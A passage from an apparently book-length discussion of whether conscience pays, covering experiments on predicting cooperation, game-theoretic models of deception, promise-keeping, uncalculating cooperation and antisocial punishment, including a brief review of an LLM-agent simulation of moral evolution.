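The task should have been easier than Frank's in one respect, because nobody knew that a game was coming and so defectors had no reason to feign trustworthiness. But nobody had made a promise either, and the conversation may have revealed little about how people would behave when money was at stake. Over 90 per cent of players made the same choice towards both partners, so there was a consistent pattern to detect. Players mostly guessed that others would treat them as they had treated the others, with 87 per cent of guesses matching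 the guesser's own choice. They guessed after choosing, and may have wanted to justify their choice.

People who watched the conversations on video did only slightly better. Those who did not know about the game beforehand got 228 of 409 guesses right, against 210.4 expected by chance, a difference just short of statistical significance. The improvement over chance came entirely from people judging the opposite sex, which Manson and colleagues had not predicted and which may be an accident.

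Two other experiments with unannounced games found more evidence that strangers can predict each other's choices. As Manson and colleagues report, the psychologist David DeSteno and others found that strangers who talked face to face made better predictions than strangers who used a web chat. A 1997 experiment by Kikuchi and others found that only generally trusting people predicted accurately. Strangers may therefore learn something about how the other will play even from small talk, but there is considerably stronger evidence that they can judge whether someone means to cooperate in a game they have discussed.

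### Is this accuracy good enough?

A simple calculation shows how accurately people would have to judge each other's honesty for honesty to beat cheating. Suppose strangers meet at random and can either play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 or take a safe option worth 1 to each. Honest people make up a share m of the population. They play only if their partner looks honest to them, and then always cooperate. Dishonest people are always willing to play, and always defect.

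Let h be the chance that an honest person looks honest to a partner, and f the chance that a dishonest person does. Two honest people play only if each trusts the other, which has probability h² if their judgements are independent. In that case each gains 2 compared with the safe option. An honest person who trusts a cheat loses 1, and the cheat gains 4. Average earnings are therefore:

- honest people: 1 + 2h²m − f(1 − m)
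- dishonest people: 1 + 4fm

The following table assumes that half the population is honest and that honest people look honest 80 per cent of the time.

| Odds ratio | Cheats who look honest | Honest person earns | Dishonest person earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (guessing) | 80% | 1.24 | 2.60 |
| 2.19 (six studies combined) | 65% | 1.32 | 2.29 |
| 3.57 (top of the margin of error) | 53% | 1.38 | 2.06 |
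| 5.5 (the 1993 experiment) | 42% | 1.43 | 1.84 |
| 20 | 17% | 1.56 | 1.33 |

Cheats earn more than honest people at every level of accuracy that the combined evidence supports. Honest people would do as well only if the odds ratio were about 11.6. Being stricter or more lenient about whom to trust does not solve the problem. Even if people used the standard that most favoured the honest over the dishonest, and the odds ratio were the same at every standard, it would have to exceed 8.9 when half the population is honest and 6.8 when nearly everyone is.

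At an odds ratio of 2.19, the honest people in this example would each earn 1.5 instead of 1.32 if they all ignored their impressions and trusted everybody, because they would no longer turn one another away. Cheats would earn 3. An honest person who did this alone would earn slightly less than before, 1.30, because other honest people would still turn her away a fifth of the time.

The trust game is less demanding, because only Ann has to judge. If she trusts Ben whenever he looks conscientious, he earns 1 + h on average with a conscience and 1 + 2f without one, so he does better with a conscience if h is more than twice f. With h at 80 per cent, the odds ratio must be above 6. The odds ratio in the 1993 experiment came close to 6, but the combined estimate is far below it.

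These figures describe strangers after half an hour at most. People usually know their business partners and friends for much longer, which might make them better judges, but the evidence is thin. In Brosig's experiment, the few predictions between people who already knew each other were all correct. In the first study by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances were right 70 per cent of the time, slightly below the rate expected by chance. Acquaintances also have reputations to protect, so people who predict an acquaintance's choice correctly may be judging that person's interests rather than their conscience.

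*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* reports that students who had never cooperated were more likely to attract several partners than those who had cooperated most, even though the students choosing could compare candidates and did not have to accept a doubtful one. The students sat in two facing groups of seven. They first played five games against unidentified partners, which showed how willing each student was to cooperate, and later chose whom in the other group to play with. In two series of sessions, 18 and 22 per cent of those who had never cooperated attracted more than one partner, compared with 12 and 3 per cent of those who had cooperated most.

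When Misha Myagkov and John Orbell auctioned the right to play with particular people, the students also bid more for defectors. The experimenters had expected errors in both directions to be equally common, and ran the second series because the first had surprised them so much. They concluded that defectors were better at creating a false impression than the others were at seeing through it. Only 27 of the 234 students were frequent cooperators, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the idea that freedom to choose partners will by itself bring honest people together.

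### The secret handshake

Even an accurate sign of conscience may lose its value over time, because anyone who can copy the sign without having the conscience will benefit. The economist Arthur Robson's 1990 paper, *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, examines how such signs could get started. It considers games with more than one stable outcome, where the population has settled on a worse one. A mutant appears with a signal that doesn't lower its payoff. It plays the better strategy with others who give the signal and does what everyone else does with those who don't. This "secret handshake" lets the mutants get higher payoffs among themselves while doing no worse against the rest.

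Suppose the population plays a stag hunt, in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2. If everyone defects, a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutants with the handshake get 3 from each other and 1 from everybody else, so they spread. An impostor who learns the handshake and then defects gets 2 from the mutants, but he would get 3 by cooperating, so he has no reason to cheat and cooperation is safe.

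In a prisoner's dilemma, the handshake begins to spread in the same way, but an impostor who gives it and then defects now gets 5 from each of the mutants. If 90 per cent of the population are mutants who use the handshake honestly, 9 per cent are ordinary defectors and 1 per cent are impostors, the mutants earn 2.79 on average and the impostors 4.6. Under the replicator equation, the impostors' share grows by about 74 per cent in one generation. Once they have taken over, the handshake no longer identifies cooperators and everyone earns 1 again.

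A new signal could then start the process again, until impostors learned that one as well. The long-run level of cooperation depends on how quickly new signals appear and how quickly impostors copy them. Each new signal must also arrive with a tendency to recognise it in others and cooperate with those who have it, and it must initially be rare among ordinary defectors.

Making the signal difficult or burdensome for defectors helps only as long as it stays that way. Manson and colleagues point out that selection would favour any mutation that let defectors give the signal as easily as cooperators do. They also cite theoretical work in which defectors can invade even when cooperators feel guilt and can predict behaviour. An arms race between deceivers and sceptical observers is also possible, and could produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation.

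Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, ask where such a race could end. In their model, selection acts both on what people want and on how sophisticated they are. Sophistication directly lowers fitness, but in some encounters it lets a person deceive a less sophisticated opponent about what she herself wants and intends. In the other encounters, people see each other's preferences.

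Heller and Mohlin find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs, someone who defects on a cooperator gains 2. Suppose that deception succeeds in a share q of encounters and that the sophistication it requires costs k per encounter. A deceiver who cooperates when others can see through her and defects when they can't gains 2q − k on average, so she loses by deceiving if the effective cost, k/q, is greater than 2. If deception succeeds in a quarter of encounters, a cost of more than 0.5 per encounter is enough to protect cooperation. If it succeeds in 60 per cent of them, the cost must be more than 1.2, which is 40 per cent of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

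This condition specifies more exactly how hard a conscience must be to fake. Cooperation can remain stable even if some deception succeeds, provided that deceiving well takes enough effort or other resources. The prediction experiments show how often defectors pass for cooperators, but they do not measure the effort or resources this takes, so they cannot settle whether the condition holds among real people. Lying to a stranger for half an hour does not seem to take much, although maintaining a false character for years might.

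### Smiles and other involuntary signs

Smiles are a natural test of Frank's claim that involuntary signs of emotion are hard to imitate. Psychologists distinguish a Duchenne smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes as well as the mouth, from a polite smile that uses only the mouth. Many have regarded the Duchenne smile as a sign of real pleasure because the muscles around the eyes are hard to tighten deliberately. If Frank is right, Duchenne smiles should predict better than polite ones whether someone will keep a promise.

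Lawrence Reed and two colleagues examined people's faces while they promised to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. According to Manson and colleagues, those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate than those who showed contempt, whether or not they gave Duchenne smiles, which are supposed to be hard to fake. Facial expressions were therefore somewhat informative, but Duchenne smiles had no apparent advantage over smiles that anybody can produce, so the result does not support Frank's explanation of why the signal is reliable.

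Contempt may be the more useful sign, because a defector would want to hide it and presumably would if that were easy. Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest something similar, that spotting signs of defection may matter more than showing signs of cooperation. In the studies where people predicted accurately, the results fitted slightly better with differences in how well people guessed than with differences in how well players communicated their intentions. If so, people would be better at avoiding some cheats than at finding people with a conscience.

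Gestures have proved less dependable. DeSteno and others reported that people who more often crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands or face gave less money to their partners afterwards. Manson and colleagues counted the same four movements in their own videos and found that they predicted neither who defected nor whom others expected to defect. DeSteno's team also programmed a humanoid robot to make these movements, and people expected it to give less. The robot had no feelings to reveal, so the movements alone must have changed what people expected. A person who learned to avoid them might therefore seem more trustworthy than they are.

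Superficial charm may make some people seem more trustworthy than they are. Manson and colleagues gave their students a questionnaire that measured mild psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a willingness to manipulate others. After accounting for whether people chose to cooperate themselves, they found that people expected more cooperation from partners with higher scores. But those partners were more likely than others to defect on someone who had often interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common.

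The more general idea that expressive people are more cooperative has some support. Joanna Schug and others found that people who made generous offers in an ultimatum game also showed more emotion when they received unfair ones. An expressive person might find it harder to hide bad intentions, so her partners could trust her face more than a less expressive person's. But expressiveness is weaker evidence than a sign that only a conscience can produce, and an expressive person who feels no guilt about cheating would show none.

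### Agreements with compensation

People who can't read each other's characters can instead agree on a penalty for defecting. In 2012 the computer scientists The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco Santos modelled agents who propose such an agreement before a prisoner's dilemma. The proposer gives up some of their payoff to arrange it. Anyone who accepts and then defects must compensate the other player, and the proposer does not play with those who refuse.

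Suppose the compensation is d and arranging the agreement costs the proposer e. With the standard payoffs, someone who signs and then defects on a cooperator receives 5 − d, while someone who keeps the agreement receives 3. A maximiser therefore cooperates if d is greater than 2. The proposer then earns 3 − e, which is better than the safe payoff of 1 if e is less than 2. If the other player defects anyway, the proposer receives d − e, which is no worse than the safe payoff if d is at least 1 + e.

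Nobody in this arrangement needs a conscience or has to know whether anyone else has one. If e is 0.5 and d is 2.5, two maximisers cooperate, and the proposer earns 2.5. In the earlier example, honest people earned 1.32 each by relying on their impressions, and would have earned 1.5 if they had all trusted everybody. An honest person therefore does better by proposing agreements than by either of these methods if the arrangement cost is below 1.5, assuming that everyone who would otherwise cheat is a maximiser who responds to the threat of compensation.

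The agreement removes the need to recognise honest people, but proposing it has a cost, e. Someone who only accepts proposals earns 3, while the proposer earns 3 − e, so each person would rather the other proposed. If both wait, neither benefits. They can reduce this problem by sharing the cost, so that each earns 3 − e/2.

Compensation also has to be enforceable. A maximiser who has just defected gains nothing by paying voluntarily, so either someone else must be able to make him pay or he must hand over a deposit before play begins. Courts can enforce payment and escrow agents can hold deposits, but both add to the cost of each agreement and have to be trustworthy themselves.

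Above all, somebody must be able to establish that a breach took place. If only a share z of breaches can be established, the expected compensation is zd, and a maximiser keeps the agreement only if d exceeds 2/z. If one breach in four is established, d must be more than 8, which is over one and a half times the most that a player can earn from the game. Many people could not pay that much, and few would sign such an agreement if an honest mistake could be taken for a breach. If nobody can detect shirking, as in Frank's example of the two firms, no amount of compensation will deter it. A partner's conscience would be most valuable in these dealings, where the other side has to rely on its own judgement of character.

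## Whether the moral rule should be unconditional

People who can't tell honest partners from cheats could cooperate with everyone. This rule is unconditional in the sense that it ignores what the partner does. A rule can also be unconditional by ignoring how much the agent would gain by defecting, but the arguments for that kind of rule are different.

### Unconditional cooperators among reciprocators

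Besides enriching defectors, unconditional cooperators can put other cooperators at risk. Suppose that some people in a population play tit-for-tat, some always cooperate and some always defect. They meet at random and play ten rounds with each partner. The table shows what the player in each row earns in total from each kind of partner:

| | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
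| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defects | 14 | 50 | 10 |

While there are no defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators behave identically and earn 30 each. Selection favours neither, so the share of unconditional cooperators, m, can rise by chance. A rare defector earns 14 + 36m on average, which exceeds 30 once m is above 4/9 (about 44 per cent). Longer games raise this threshold only slightly, because with n rounds it is (n − 2)/(2n − 2), which is always below one half.

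Suppose 60 per cent of the population always cooperate, 35 per cent play tit-for-tat and 5 per cent always defect. Under the replicator equation, defectors grow to about 37 per cent in 15 generations, while unconditional cooperators fall to 23 per cent. Average earnings drop from 29 to 21. The defectors then have fewer people to exploit, and tit-for-tat players recover because they lose much less to defectors than unconditional cooperators do. The population ends up with about 84 per cent tit-for-tat players, 16 per cent unconditional cooperators and no defectors, until chance starts the process again.

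Cooperation recovers only if enough reciprocators survive. Once only tit-for-tat players and defectors remain, tit-for-tat earns more than defection only if its share of the population is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. If unconditional cooperators have almost entirely replaced reciprocators before the defectors arrive, defection can take over permanently.

This is an argument for retaliating against defectors, but Danielson went further in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He described computer agents that could inspect one another before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. His conditional cooperators cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them. His reciprocal cooperators do so only if the partner's cooperation depends on their own, so they defect against agents who would cooperate anyway. Both kinds earn 3 from each other and 1 from a defector. But a conditional cooperator earns 3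 from an unconditional cooperator, while a reciprocal cooperator earns 5.

Reciprocal cooperators therefore do better wherever there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. They also make unconditional cooperators rarer, which leaves ordinary defectors fewer agents to exploit. It seems a stretch to call an agent moral when it takes advantage of the most trusting agents it meets. But it does show some restraint, because it settles for a payoff of 3 with a partner who cooperates conditionally.

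Danielson's agents need to know why a partner is cooperating, which is harder to judge than whether the partner will cooperate. Suppose a reciprocal cooperator defects against someone who seems to cooperate unconditionally but might be a conditional cooperator. If his cooperation is unconditional, she gets 5. If it is conditional and he sees what she is about to do, he defects too and she gets 1. She would get 3 by cooperating in either case, so defecting is the better choice only if he is more likely than not to be unconditional. Given how poorly strangers judge one another, few people could apply Danielson's rule safely.

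### Mistakes and forgiveness

Unconditional cooperation has an advantage when people make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to constant mutual defection. If mistakes are rare and the game is very long, each player averages 2.25 a round.

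A feud can't develop if one of the two players always cooperates, because a mistake then causes at most one act of retaliation. In a population that plays tit-for-tat and sometimes makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators therefore earn close to 3 a round, more than anyone else. They no longer need luck to become common, because selection increases their share until defectors can invade.

Reciprocators can avoid long feuds without giving up retaliation. Suppose a player forgives a share g of her partner's defections. A maximiser who defects once gains 2 immediately. If he cooperates in the next round, she retaliates with probability 1 − g, which leaves him with 0 instead of 3. In a long game, his expected loss is greater than his gain if 3(1 − g) is greater than 2, so she can forgive almost one defection in three without inviting exploitation. If both players do this, a feud has nearly a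 one in three chance of ending in each round. Mistakes are therefore a reason to forgive some defections, but not all of them.

### When judging others is difficult

An unconditional cooperator doesn't need to work out who deserves cooperation, and others can easily understand her rule. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined these advantages in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers, where a language model, GPT-5-mini, controlled each agent.

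Each run started with eight agents, two each of four types. Universal agents had instructions to help anyone and harm nobody, even when others exploited them. Reciprocal agents helped those who showed similar concern for others. Kin-focused agents helped only relatives, and selfish agents helped nobody, not even their own children. Agents could gather plants safely or hunt animals for more food at the risk of injury. They could also talk, share food, rob and fight. Children inherited their parents' type.

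Zhou and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times. They counted a type as surviving if any of its members were alive after 80 steps:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents did best when agents could not see each other's types. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them, while universal agents never turned away a good partner or gave others a reason to suspect them. When food was plentiful and types were visible, universal agents did worse than kin-focused agents, who accepted their help and spent the surplus on their own families.

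When agents had one round of conversation before acting instead of two, reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two. These results do not support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that universal agents also lead when agents lack the time to judge others.

The result for hidden types also rests on only four runs. A type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive all four about 6 per cent of the time. A type counts as surviving whether one agent remains or many. A separate model, GPT-5, identified agents' types from their behaviour with 89 per cent accuracy, so the agents mostly followed their instructions. But this means the universal agents helped everyone because the researchers told them to.

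The selfish agents were also easy to recognise. According to the published version, *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2026), their aggression quickly revealed them when types were hidden. Kin-focused agents passed as cooperative for longer, and survived in two of the four runs. An agent that behaved well until it had a large opportunity to cheat would be a harder test for universal cooperation. The simulation also didn't let new defectors appear by mutation after universal agents had become common, which is when unconditional cooperation is most vulnerable. It supports giving strangers the benefit of the doubt when wrongly excluding an ally is a serious loss, but gives little reason to keep cooperating with known defectors.

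### Cooperating without checking the cost

A rule that applies however large the temptation is avoids most of these problems, because someone who follows it can still refuse to deal with defectors. The conscientious agents in Odouard and colleagues' simulations follow such a rule when most of their group cooperates. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains how this kind of rule can win a partner's trust, and gives the example of a colleague who makes a better impression by agreeing at once to proofread a paper than by first asking how long it is.

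Suppose Lena promises to look after Omar's animals whenever he travels. On each trip, they both gain 1 if she keeps her promise. If she instead abandons the animals for other work, Omar would lose 5. The other work usually pays 2, but on one trip in five it pays 10. Before each trip, Lena can check what the other work pays, and Omar can see whether she checks. After each trip, he decides whether to continue the arrangement. If he continues it, there is a 75 per cent chance he will need her again.

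Lena's expected earnings depend on what makes Omar end the arrangement:

| What Lena does | Omar leaves if she checks or breaks her promise | Omar leaves only if she breaks her promise |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her promise without checking | 4 | 4 |
| Checks, but always keeps her promise | 1 | 4 |
| Checks, and keeps her promise only when the other work pays 2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Always breaks her promise | 3.6 | 3.6 |

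If Omar tolerates checking, Lena does best by waiting for a well-paid job and then letting him down. He then loses 0.5 on average over the whole arrangement, so he would have been better off without her. If he leaves as soon as she checks, she does best by keeping her promise without checking, and each of them earns 4.

Lena couldn't make Omar trust her by checking what the other work pays and promising to resist it. On the trips when it pays 10, she would gain more by taking it than the 4 she can expect from continuing with him. If she never checks, she compares that 4 with the other work's average pay, which is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, so she has a selfish reason to keep all her promises.

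More generally, let a be what cooperation earns the first player in each round, w the chance of another round, and p the chance that the temptation is low. Let L and H be the payoffs from defecting when the temptation is low and high. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, while cooperating after looking is not, if

pL + (1 − p)H ≤ a/(1 − w) < H.

The partner must also lose on average by dealing with someone who cooperates only when the temptation is low. In the example, Omar would gain 1 on four trips out of five and lose 5 on the other, an average loss of 0.2 per trip.

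These conditions explain why people sometimes accept calculating partners. If the highest temptation were 3.5, Lena would keep her promise even after checking, and Omar would have no reason to mind her checking. If well-paid work came up on three trips in ten, the average temptation would be 4.4, and Lena would break her promise even without checking. Refusing to check is most useful when large temptations are rare but giving in to them does a lot of damage.

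Even then, trust isn't guaranteed, because there is also an equilibrium in which the first player always defects and the second always leaves. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that learned by the replicator equation from random starting mixtures of strategies, some ended up in that equilibrium.

Omar can only stay or leave, so the model has no bearing on whether Lena should cooperate with a cheat. It supports keeping a promise without considering how tempting it is to break it, but it doesn't support tolerating a partner's betrayal or ignoring the consequences for other people. As Hoffman and colleagues point out, voters want a politician to think carefully about how many people a war would kill, but not about how it would affect the next election.

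### Trust in a single meeting

In the version with repeated meetings, Omar leaves as soon as Lena checks only if he expects her to go on to break her promise even when the other work pays little. But someone who checks might well keep her promise in that case. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, remove this problem by letting the partner (here Omar) decide before the first player (Lena) acts.

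The first player chooses whether to look at the temptation. Her partner sees whether she looked, then decides whether to stay or leave. If he leaves, both get 0. If he stays, she cooperates or defects. In the paper's example, each player gets 4 if she cooperates. If she defects, she gets 1 when the temptation is low and 5 when it is high, and he loses 10 when it is high. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, she therefore does better by cooperating when the temptation is low.

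If she hasn't looked, she expects 5 − 4p from defecting, where p is again the chance of a low temptation. She therefore cooperates if p is at least one quarter. If she has looked, she cooperates only when the temptation is low, and her partner expects 4p − 10(1 − p) from staying. That is at least 0 only if p is 5/7 or more, about 71 per cent. There are three possible outcomes:

| Chance of a low temptation | What happens | First player earns | Partner earns |
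|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | The partner leaves | 0 | 0 |
| 25% to 71% | She doesn't look, he stays, and she cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| 71% or more | She looks, he stays anyway, and she cooperates only when it pays | 5 − p | 14p − 10 |

When high temptations become rare enough, the partner puts up with an opportunist and cooperation becomes less reliable. At p = 0.8, the first player earns 4.2 and her partner earns only 1.2. She then has no selfish reason to avoid looking at the temptation, because he would stay either way. Hilbe and colleagues also find that not looking is easiest to sustain when the most tempting defections are also the ones that harm the partner most.

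They present this as an improvement on Frank's theory of commitment. Frank has to assume that nobody can imitate a conscience and then defect, whereas their model only requires that nobody can look while pretending not to. People who are calculating do sometimes reveal it by hesitating or asking questions.

However, once her partner has decided to stay, the first player in this model cannot look, though in everyday life she often could. If p is 0.5, looking at that point raises her expected payoff from 4 to 4.5 and leaves her partner with an average loss of 3. He can safely trust her only if the information is no longer available, if he would still notice her looking, or if she has a lasting reluctance to look. Such a reluctance again requires an inner motive that others can recognise. Some temptations, such as the cash in a lost wallet, are impossible to overlook, and resisting them takes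 a conscience of the kind Frank described.

### Experiments on uncalculating cooperation

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In one, participants chose whether to find out the exact cost of cooperating. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants took to decide. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating ones were in fact more trustworthy.

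In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one central result from the paper. They used 1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original, and found no statistically significant effect. They had chosen the sample size to give a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. The paper's other results may still hold, but the experiments no longer provide firm support for the theory.

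Related findings are mixed. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read about someone returning a lost wallet judged that person more favourably if he or she had not hesitated. They also use their model to explain why people seem to cooperate more when they decide quickly. But *Registered replication report*, which repeated the best-known experiment on this subject, found no evidence that time pressure itself makes people more cooperative. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, contributions did differ by about 10 percentage points, but probably because obeying the limits selected different kinds of people. The theory requires quick cooperators to be more reliable than slow ones, which could be true even if haste does not cause cooperation.

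In *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation*, Lugrin, Konovalov and Ruff (2025) studied literal looking by tracking people's eye movements in single prisoner's dilemmas. People's choices were related to which outcomes they looked at. This makes it plausible that people can cooperate partly by keeping their attention off the temptation to defect, but it does not show that partners notice or reward this.

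Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people may also avoid checking whether they will meet a partner again, which would explain why they cooperate with strangers they will never see again. *Why humans might help strangers*, a review, describes a rival explanation. If wrongly assuming that nobody is watching does more harm than helping unnecessarily, people do best to act most of the time as though someone were watching. This explanation does not require others to admire people for not checking. Hoffman and colleagues' explanation also predicts that people will disapprove of those who behave differently when they know they are meeting someone for the last time.

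### Whether models can capture a moral motive

Lena may keep her promise because it would be wrong to break it, or because she wants Omar to hire her again. Kant held that only the first kind of motive gives an action moral worth. Most models described so far represent what agents do rather than why they do it, and some philosophers doubt that such models can explain morality at all.

Volkov's *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (2026) sets out objections by Justin D'Arms and J. McKenzie Alexander. D'Arms argued that people who could learn fair behaviour simply from its benefits would have no need for guilt, so a model that explains fairness in this way leaves out part of what it should explain. Alexander argued that adding psychological detail would not help, because one could always read the model as describing people who only act as if they were moral. Volkov illustrates this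 with a world whose inhabitants recite rules for success each morning and punish unfairness exactly as real people do, but without anger or any sense that punishment is deserved. A model of behaviour would fit that world and ours equally well.

Volkov replies that a model can include the part of an emotion that affects decisions, such as the urge to punish that comes with anger. In a small demonstration, 200 agents on a network play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Some can feel anger, which makes betrayal worse for them and punishing it satisfying. Volkov counts these agents as moral in a limited sense because they have the emotion, even when they defect.

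The demonstration separates motives from moves, but it does not explain well why anger would last. With one of Volkov's settings, an ordinary cooperator who meets a defector gets 1, while an angry cooperator who punishes the defector gets 1.5, including the pain of betrayal and the satisfaction of revenge. Without those feelings, the angry cooperator would get only 0.5. Agents appear to change type according to the totals that include feelings, so anger can spread because it is satisfying, even if it leaves the angry agent materially worse off. In the indirect evolutionary approach, only the 0.5 would count. Volkov calls the demonstration a very poor model of real anger, intended only to show that such models are possible, and accepts that no model of this kind can explain what an emotion feels like.

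Hoffman and colleagues' model captures another aspect of motive. Someone who checks how large the temptation is and someone who doesn't may both keep today's promise, but they would behave differently if it were large, so a partner deciding whom to trust needs to know who checks. The model does not distinguish refusing to check because a promise is a promise from refusing because checking would make a bad impression. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people do not usually calculate the benefits of not checking, and that the feeling that checking is wrong may have spread because it benefited those who had it. If so, a person's motive can be sincerely moral even though it spread for another reason. The sincere person and the one who cares only about appearances would then behave differently when they could check in secret.

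## What moral agents pay, and whether they last

Someone who keeps her promises even in secret will sometimes earn less than someone who keeps them only for show. If she cooperates with a defector in a single prisoner's dilemma, she gets 0 instead of 1, so exploitation lowers her payoff by 1 (P − S). If she cooperates with a cooperator, she gets 3 when she could have had 5, so she forgoes 2 (T − R).

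Suppose that partners meet at random, a share m of the population are unconditional moral cooperators, and the rest defect. Each moral cooperator then loses an average of 1 − m to exploitation and forgoes an average of 2m by resisting the temptation to defect. When moral cooperators make up a tenth of the population, these figures are 0.9 and 0.2. When they make up nine tenths, the figures are 0.1 and 1.8. Only exploitation leaves them worse off than mutual defection would. A conditional cooperator who can recognise defectors avoids exploitation, but anyone who cooperates with a cooperator in a single game forgoes the gain from defecting.

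Resilient cooperators earned less than the other players in the month of ten-round games, but experiments do not always find a large difference between types. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010) studied people playing the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In simulations fitted to the players' behaviour, those who mostly cooperated, those who mostly defected and conditional cooperators had almost identical distributions of earnings. Defection was more profitable in the first of the study's two experiments, where cooperation took longer to decline and defectors had more people to exploit.

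### Hostility towards the generous

Moral agents can also lose because other people resent them. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and each token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to all four members. Contributing all 20 therefore left a player 12 tokens worse off than contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

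In another ten rounds, players could punish one another after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. If others spent four tokens punishing a contributor, that contributor lost 12 tokens, the same amount as they lost by contributing everything.

Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. They found it in every city, but in very different amounts. The table gives average contributions in seven of the cities, starting with the one that had the most antisocial punishment and ending with the one that had the least:

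| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |

Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment increased cooperation, but in five of the 16 cities it made no significant difference. Low contributors also responded less to punishment in cities where antisocial punishment was more common. A maximiser has a reason to contribute more only if contributors are punished less than free riders, so punishing contributors weakens the incentive that moral punishers create.

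Revenge probably explains much of this hostility. Players punished contributors more after being punished. They didn't know who had punished them, but may have suspected the contributors, who were the most likely to punish free riders, so a contributor could suffer revenge without having punished anyone. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and benefit fraud, but a comparison of student groups from 16 cities cannot establish that one caused the other.

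These results do not show that people especially dislike exceptional generosity. The definition of antisocial punishment includes punishing someone who contributed exactly as much as the punisher. In most cities, people also punished high contributors less the more they had contributed.

Parks and Stone (2010), in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, tested reactions to exceptional generosity more directly. Live Science's *Moochers and Do-Gooders Both Shunned, Study Finds* describes the first of their four studies. Each of 104 students believed they were in a group of five, but a computer played the other four members. Members could put points in a bank, which doubled them, and then take some out. Three of the computer's players made moderate choices, and the fourth made more extreme ones.

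The students wanted to expel a generous member, who contributed a lot and took little, about as strongly as a selfish member, who did the opposite. Two more studies found the same reaction and ruled out the explanation that generous members seemed confused or unpredictable. In the fourth study, nearly two thirds of the reasons students gave were that the generous member made others look bad, and about a third were that the member was too different from everyone else. According to WSU News, most participants did not want to work with the generous member again.

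These students only had to say that someone should leave, which is easier than giving up what that person contributes. They were also indifferent to members who took out as much as they had put in. A moral agent who contributes generously but accepts her share of the benefits may therefore attract less hostility than one who refuses them. In *Generosity Can Breed Contempt*, Kraft reports a later experiment with 310 volunteers, which again found that people shunned both the least and the most generous members.

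### Generosity and the choice of partners

People have more reason to resent a generous rival when both are looking for partners. Pleasant and Barclay (2018), in *Why Hate the Good Guy?*, found more antisocial punishment (punishment of cooperators) in a public goods game when players were competing for partners. A player can win such a competition by contributing more or by discouraging others from contributing. About 20 per cent of punishment in such experiments falls on the most cooperative members, according to The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*.

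Players compete to be generous because people generally prefer generous partners. *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (Hardy and Van Vugt, 2006) found that when contributions were public, the most altruistic members gained the highest status in their groups and were the most popular choice as partners. In an experiment in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay and Willer, 2007), two people could each donate up to ten dollars before one of them was paired with a third player. They competed to be more generous when the third player could choose between them.

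A generous person can benefit from this preference even if nobody repays her. As *Why humans might help strangers* points out, a partner who chooses her for a mutually profitable arrangement does not have to give anything up. With the standard payoffs, resisting a temptation lowers her payoff by 2, and mutual cooperation gives her 2 more than mutual defection. She therefore breaks even if each temptation she resists brings her one game of mutual cooperation that she would not otherwise have had.

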